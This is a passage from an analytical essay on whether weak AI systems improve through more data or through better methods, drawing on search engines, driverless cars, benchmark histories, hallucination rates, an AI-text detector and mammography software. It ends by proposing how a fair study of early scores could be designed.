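This is good evidence for the fourth premise, since the learner stayed the same and only the data changed. It also shows that more data helps mainly with rare queries. Suppose that an engine needs 100 past searches for a query before it can rank the results well. It will have 100 records of a query that makes up one search in 10,000 after a million searches in total, and further records of that query add little, but for a query that makes up one search in 100 million it needs 10 billion searches. An engine with a tenth of the traffic takes ten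 times as long to reach that total, and by then people will be searching for something else. Klein and colleagues concluded that making large search engines share their data would be necessary for more competition but probably not sufficient.

Amazon's sales forecasts point to a different limit. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, used the company's own retail data to ask how forecasts improve with the number of products, N, and with the number of periods for which a product has been on sale, T. In theory, the relative error should shrink in proportion to

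1/√N + 1/√T.

If each term accounted for 10 points of error, quadrupling both N and T would reduce the total from 20 points to 10, and quadrupling only one would reduce it to 15. In practice, forecasts improved as products built up a longer history, but adding products made essentially no difference.

A plausible reason is that last year's sales of a kettle help predict this year's sales of the same kettle far more than sales of ten thousand other products do. Growth mostly adds the less useful kind of data. A successful shop can add thousands of products in a month, but it needs five years to collect a five-year sales history for a new one. The same could be true of mole photographs. A second photograph of a patient's mole, taken a year later, might help more with that patient than photographs of a hundred strangers, and adding customers wouldn't make it available any sooner.

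The 2018 working paper behind the Amazon study also found that forecasts had improved over time for reasons that neither N nor T explained, and attributed this to new models and better technology. So even at Amazon, some of the improvement that an outsider would have credited to data probably had another cause.

### Driverless cars

Rare cases matter most where a single mistake can kill someone, as with driverless cars. Forecasts for these cars have been confident, partly because a large fleet seemed bound to meet every situation eventually. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, predicted that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road by the following year.

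Ordinary driving supplies plenty of data about ordinary driving. Suppose that the troublesome events a car can meet fall into three groups:

| Frequency of each kind of event | Number of kinds | Frequency of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| once in 1 million miles | 10 | once in 100,000 miles |
| once in 10 million miles | 100 | once in 100,000 miles |
| once in 100 million miles | 1,000 | once in 100,000 miles |

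Suppose also that the software needs about ten encounters with a kind of event to learn to handle it. After roughly 10 million miles it can handle the ten most common kinds, which removes a third of the trouble. The next third takes about 100 million miles, and the last takes a billion. A company that saw the first third disappear within a year and expected the rest to take two more would be badly wrong, even though its cars kept learning exactly as before.

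Rare events also make it hard to know how large the gap is. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe by this measure, a company would need them to drive about 300 million miles without a death. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven about 20 million miles on public roads when it opened its driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. Average human drivers would have caused about 0.2 deaths over that distance, so a record of no deaths could not have distinguished a car much safer than people from one several times more dangerous. Companies therefore also study minor crashes and near misses, which are common enough to count. These may have different causes from fatal crashes, however.

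By early 2026, Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Tesla had started its own taxi service only in June 2025, in Austin, at first with an employee on board to supervise. If miles mattered most, Tesla should have been ahead, because its customers had driven billions of miles with its driver-assistance software on, far more than Waymo's test cars had.

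Comparing Waymo with Tesla cannot isolate the effect of data, because the companies' methods and tasks also differ. Waymo's cars have laser scanners and radar as well as cameras, follow detailed maps, and stay within areas the company has prepared. Tesla relied on cameras and wanted its cars to drive anywhere, which is a harder task. The argument from data leaves out such differences. It assumes that the developer only waits for the cars to drive more miles, but Waymo also raised the limit on how well its cars could drive by adding inputs, and made their task easier by restricting where they drive.

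Developers can also collect more examples of rare events deliberately. They can program a fleet to send back scenes of a particular kind, stage them on a test track, or simulate them, as Waymo did for billions of virtual miles. The pessimistic arithmetic in the table then applies less strongly, because the cars no longer need to meet each event by chance. But engineers have to know which events to look for, and simulated pedestrians behave only as their programmers expect pedestrians to behave.

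### Better methods and better data

If data from users don't close most gaps, better algorithms might. For language models, some evidence of this comes from the companies that build them. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of the recent growth in models' capabilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training.

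A model's capabilities can change substantially after pretraining. Three of Anthropic's earlier models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. Radar Digital attributes such gains to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, also scored higher on the index than GPT-4.5 (149 versus 137), although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. Anthropic did not test all the models under the same conditions, so small differences in the index may mean little.

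*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind wrote with funding from Google DeepMind, estimates how much better methods contribute. It uses benchmark scores to put 179 models on a single scale of capability, C, and assumes that

C = k·log F + b,

where F is the amount of computing used in training, k is the return to computing, and b is the quality of the training recipe. To find k, it compares models of different sizes within a family that share a recipe. It then attributes to b whatever improvement computing does not explain. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by about 0.3 a year among the leading models. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.3/0.168), or about six, each year.

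The best models gained about 0.55 units a year in all. With computing held constant, better recipes would have added about 0.3, or slightly more than half. That is less than Kaplan's "dominated" suggests, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that he was wrong. Only three model families had enough data to estimate k, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA, and the annual reduction in computing needed could be anything from none to 50-fold, depending on the family.

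Other estimates vary just as much. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold each year from 2023 to 2025. It reports that earlier work on models from 2012 to 2023 found a threefold reduction each year. The estimates differ partly because the higher figure includes training after pretraining and follows the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute, so it measures how quickly others can catch up with the leaders.

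A "recipe" in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes the training data as well as the algorithms, so none of this means that data are unimportant. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effects of the two. They took publicly known model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small language models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. By 2025, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent.

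The data behind this result did not come from users of the models. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that people had recommended on Reddit. The later collections drew on much more of the web, and their makers used better filters, including programs trained to predict which text would improve a model. None of these improvements required releasing a product. Data of this kind improve because researchers learn how to find and select them, so better data are partly a result of better methods.

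Together the two gains come to a factor of 44 over six years, or about 1.9 a year, well below the sixfold estimate. One reason is that Patel and Han looked only at pretraining. Another may be that their models were small. Many new methods help much more at a large scale than at a small one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that is 1.1 times as efficient in a small training run and four times as efficient in one 100,000 times larger. Small experiments would underrate such designs. They may also overrate careful filtering, since Patel and Han point out that large models have enough capacity to handle mediocre text.

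Reinforcement learning makes the distinction even harder to draw. The model learns from more data, but the data are its own attempts at problems, and its improvement depends on someone having built a reliable way to check the answers. A company could do all this before releasing the model.

More data alone therefore usually doesn't explain how a system closes a gap after release. It can explain the improvement in a product such as Cliqz, where the same algorithm gave better results once it had more records of rare queries. It is a poor explanation when the developer also changed the sensors, the filters, the model or the training. The term "more data" also doesn't distinguish a thousand new moles from a second look at one. A company that credits its users' data for an improvement can check the claim much as Patel and Han did, by training the old method on the new data and the new method on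 the old data. Suppose a mole classifier's accuracy has risen from 80% to 92% since its release. If the original method reaches only 83% when trained on today's photographs, while the new method reaches 90% when trained on the photographs available at release, most of the improvement came from the method, and another year of photographs will probably add less than the last year's progress suggests.

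## What became of systems that started weak

Both defenders and critics of a disappointing system can usually cite a precedent, because some systems that started just as badly are now excellent and others disappeared. The table lists some well-documented cases of both.

| Case | First score | Later score | Time between | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, best model | 6% (July 2025) | 98% (September 2026) | 14 months | size, data and method at once, and the test |
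| Humanity's Last Exam, best model | 8% (January 2025) | 74%, with tools (November 2026) | 22 months | size, data and method at once, and the tools |
| OpenAI's detector of AI-written text | caught 26%, wrongly flagged 9% of human text (January 2023) | none | withdrawn after 6 months | no later version to compare |
| Software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms | radiologists found 85% of cancers with it, 87% without (2003–2009) | with a successor, 29% more cancers found than without (2021–2022) | about 15 years | method and data |
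| How often Claude Fable guesses wrongly instead of admitting ignorance | 64% (Fable 5) | 73% (Fable 5.1) | a few months | a new version |

None of these cases follows a fixed learner that received only more data. Any later score comes from a successor, so it can show that the task was possible but not how accurate the original learner could have become.

### From 6% to 98% in 14 months

FrontierMath is a set of original problems written by expert mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Tier 4 is its most difficult section.

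| Model | Version of the test | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (July 2025) | original | 6% |
| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | corrected | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | corrected | 98% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (September 2026) | corrected | 100% |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the original version had 48 private problems, so o4-mini had solved three. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reports that most leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3, had solved none. A zero on such a short test is weak evidence about a model's ability, because a model able to solve 3% of problems like these would still get none of the 48 right about 23% of the time.

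The early ranking on FrontierMath's hardest problems predicted the later one poorly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% early in 2026, but its successor, Fable 5, then beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI soon retook the lead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%, and LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists GPT-6.1 Sol first, with a perfect score.

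Some of the rise came from repairs to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems (two of which were public) and removed another seven. If every flaw had made a right answer count as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original version. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would then have been about three fifths of the highest possible score, and the improvement from there to Fable 5's 88% would be much smaller than it looks.

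OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 original problems with their solutions, so its models might have trained on the answers. The results give little sign of this. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it could not. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that two earlier runs of GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems between them, five of which were among the hidden 20.

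### Tools and test conditions

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from dozens of academic subjects, each with a known answer that is hard to find quickly on the internet, according to its makers' summary on the site of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best model got 8% right in the paper that introduced the test, Phan and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

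Fable 5.2 had tools, which the models of early 2025 did not. The summary page *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code, which gives a rough idea of how much tools help. Because a model could find the answers online, the testers blocked known pages about the exam, had another model read the transcripts, and marked any answer taken from such a page as wrong. Even without tools, the best score rose from 8% to at least 56.8%.

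Refusals also affect the score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 got 53% on the exam in an independent test, a record at the time, despite refusing 9% of the questions. The model had safeguards against misuse, and refusals caused by these don't show whether it knew the answer.

Test conditions can matter far more than that. ARC-AGI-3 puts models into unfamiliar environments whose rules they have to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the testing software also preserved its earlier reasoning. If the two scores had come a year apart, they would have looked like rapid progress, although the model was the same.

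### Gains that did not spread

GPT-6 Astra, the model that solved 98% of Tier 4, did badly on some other tests. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, points out that the model came last on Humanity's Last Exam in OpenAI's own tables. It also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of computer security skills, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Some of those vulnerabilities may have appeared in its training data, so the 39% is more relevant to a buyer with new software to protect.

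Models also fall short on ordinary work and simple questions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own tasks, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related questions. Most wrong answers involved pictures, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

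Models differ most in what they do when they don't know something. AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model didn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November 2026 rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In October the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for the earlier Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) covers the Google models' launch and scores.

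If two models each get 600 of 1,000 questions right, the one with a rate of 59% gives wrong answers to 236 of the remaining 400, and the one with a rate of 4% gives wrong answers to 16. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate is useful only alongside accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra had higher accuracy than any model except Fable 5.2.

General ability does not predict this rate. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Carbon scored 59 on the firm's overall index and Opus 5.5 scored 58. Yet Opus 5.5 guessed more than four times as often. Because models of nearly equal ability differ so much, the high rates more likely come from how companies train them than from a limit on language models in general.

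New versions can also get worse. The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) described Carbon as the least likely to hallucinate, but Franzen noted that its hallucination rate was higher than Argon's. Artificial Analysis (2026) found, using an older version of the test, that Fable 5.1 attempted more questions than Fable 5 and that its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. A forecaster who knew only that Anthropic's models were improving on most tests would have wrongly expected the rate to fall.

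### A detector that lasted six months

On January 31, 2023, OpenAI released a program that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text. It caught 26% of the AI-written texts in a deliberately difficult English test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones, according to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). On July 20 the company withdrew it because of its low accuracy.

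The detector's usefulness depended on how common AI writing was. If 100 out of 1,000 essays are AI-written, a detector with these rates flags 26 of them, along with 81 essays by honest students, so about three out of four flags are wrong. Its accuracy is 84.5%, lower than the 90% of a program that never flags any essay.

OpenAI had reported that the detector's accuracy was low, but that it was much more reliable than the company's previous detector on text from recent AI systems. Anyone who extrapolated from those two versions would have expected a better third version, but OpenAI never released one.

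Detecting AI-written text also differs from classifying moles because the task keeps changing. AI companies train their models to write more like people, and users can edit a text to evade detection. If a model's writing were statistically identical to human writing, no detector could do better than chance from the text alone. The irreducible error can rise as AI writing becomes more like human writing, so a detector may need to improve just to keep its present score. OpenAI wrote at the time that it was unclear whether detection would have an advantage in the long run.

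A rival detector from Turnitin checked 65 million essays in three months, according to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023). But teachers rarely find out for certain who wrote an essay, so most of those checks produced no label a detector could learn from.

OpenAI's failure did not show that the task was impossible. Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. The best, made by Pangram, rarely missed AI text or labeled human writing as AI.

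### A medical tool that stayed weak

American regulators approved the first program for computer-aided detection in mammography in 1998. Such programs mark spots on a breast X-ray that the radiologist should look at again. Clinics adopted them widely, but after more than a decade on the market they had brought no measurable benefit. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covered more than 600,000 mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and they correctly cleared almost the same share of healthy women either way.

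Newer systems use large collections of mammograms to learn which patterns matter, whereas the old programs relied heavily on features chosen by their designers. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, screening with one of these newer systems detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*).

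The two studies can't be combined into one progress curve because their measures differ, and because Swedish screening normally uses two radiologists per mammogram while American screening usually uses one. Still, the newer system did not share the old programs' weakness.

### How cases get into the record

Models first score low on hard tests partly because of how the questions are chosen. Phan and colleagues tried candidate questions on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. This guaranteed a low score at launch, even if the models knew a great deal.

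This kind of filter can also make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model can never answer 500 of 1,000 candidate questions and has an even chance of answering each of the rest. The test's makers ask every question once and keep the ones it gets wrong, which are the first 500 and about 250 of the others. The model has scored zero on these 750 questions. If the makers ask them again, it will get about 125 right, or 17%, without having learned anything. The effect shrinks as scores rise, and it can't explain a score of 57%, let alone 74%.

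When Artificial Analysis updated AA-Omniscience, it removed questions that models had come to answer reliably (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Removing such questions lowers a model's score even if the model hasn't changed. For example, a model that correctly answers 600 of 1,000 questions scores 60%. If the test maker removes 300 questions that every model can answer, the same model correctly answers 300 of the remaining 700 and scores 43%. Artificial Analysis also replaced Humanity's Last Exam at the same time with a refined set of 1,000 questions, so scores on the new set can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

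Whole tests also drop out of the record once models do well on them. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, because models' scores were too near the top to separate them (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists nine tests that count towards its overall index and 14 retired ones, several of which have a harder version among the nine. Tests tend to attract attention when models do badly on them and lose it when models do well, so most famous score histories show rapid improvement.

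Companies withdraw weak products, so the ones still on sale make improvement look more common than it is. If 100 classifiers are released with 80% accuracy, and 30 later reach 90% while the other 70 stay at 80%, the success rate is 30%. But if the makers withdraw 60 of the 70 that didn't improve, a researcher who later looks at the products still on sale will find that 30 out of 40 improved, or 75%.

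The cases that people remember also tend to be surprising. Scott Alexander's bet about image models is well known partly because the models went from producing none of the five scenes to producing all of them, and driverless cars are a standard example because such confident forecasts failed. Products that start at 80% and reach 83% get little attention, though that may be the most common outcome. A list of famous cases is therefore likely to contain too many large gains and too many spectacular failures, and we can't use it to estimate how common either is.

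### A fair test of early scores

To find out how well first scores predict later ones, researchers would have to choose the systems before knowing what became of them. For example, they could take every medical image classifier that a regulator approved in a given year. The list would include little-known products, and a product would stay in the study even if its maker withdrew it. The researchers could count a withdrawn product as having missed the target, or keep a copy and test the last version.

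The researchers would also set the target and the deadline in advance. For the mole classifier, the question might be whether it will match the dermatologists' 95% within three years. The test should be secret, large, and written without trying the questions on any system in the study. If the researchers later found wrong answers in it, they would have to rescore both the first and latest versions of each system. Otherwise a correction to the test would look like progress by the systems, as it does with FrontierMath.

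The study would need to measure two outcomes for each system. The first is the original learner's score after retraining on the data that had arrived since release. The second is the best score of any successor, with the same tools and amount of computing allowed at each test.

Three forecasters would then each give a probability that each system will reach its target. The first knows only how often systems in general reach their target. The second also knows each system's score at release. The third knows the slope too, because every developer has retrained its system twice, on a quarter and on half of the original data. The Brier score, a standard measure of such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. A lower Brier score is better. If 30% of the systems succeed, a forecaster who says 30% every time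 gets 0.21. If the second forecaster got 0.20 and the third 0.14, the score at release would be almost no help by itself, but the slope would be well worth asking developers for.

Forecasters should have to predict a system's later score or its chance of reaching the target, rather than how much its score will rise, because noise alone would make systems with low first scores tend to show larger gains.

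A study would need more than a few dozen systems to test whether accuracy at release predicts later accuracy. Two famous cases can't test this, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly. Even if first and later scores were unrelated, a sample of 25 independent systems could easily show a correlation of 0.4 in either direction, and a sample of 100 could show 0.2. The study would need still more systems if some came from the same company or were built on the same general model, because such systems tend to succeed or fail together.

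Developers can test forecasts about fixed learners on data they already have, without waiting three years. To test a forecast about successors, they have to wait until someone builds them. Researchers could instead run a new test on old models that companies have kept, but those archives may not include the models that failed.

Prediction markets already meet some of these conditions. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* opened on the day the test was announced, when the best score was 6.25%, and let traders bet on the best score by the end of 2025. At one point they put a 78% chance on a result between 10% and 30% and a 2% chance on one above 90%. This forecast has a stated target and date, and it concerns successors to the systems first tested. A few hundred more like it, on systems chosen by a rule rather than for their fame, would show whether first scores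 help predict later ones.
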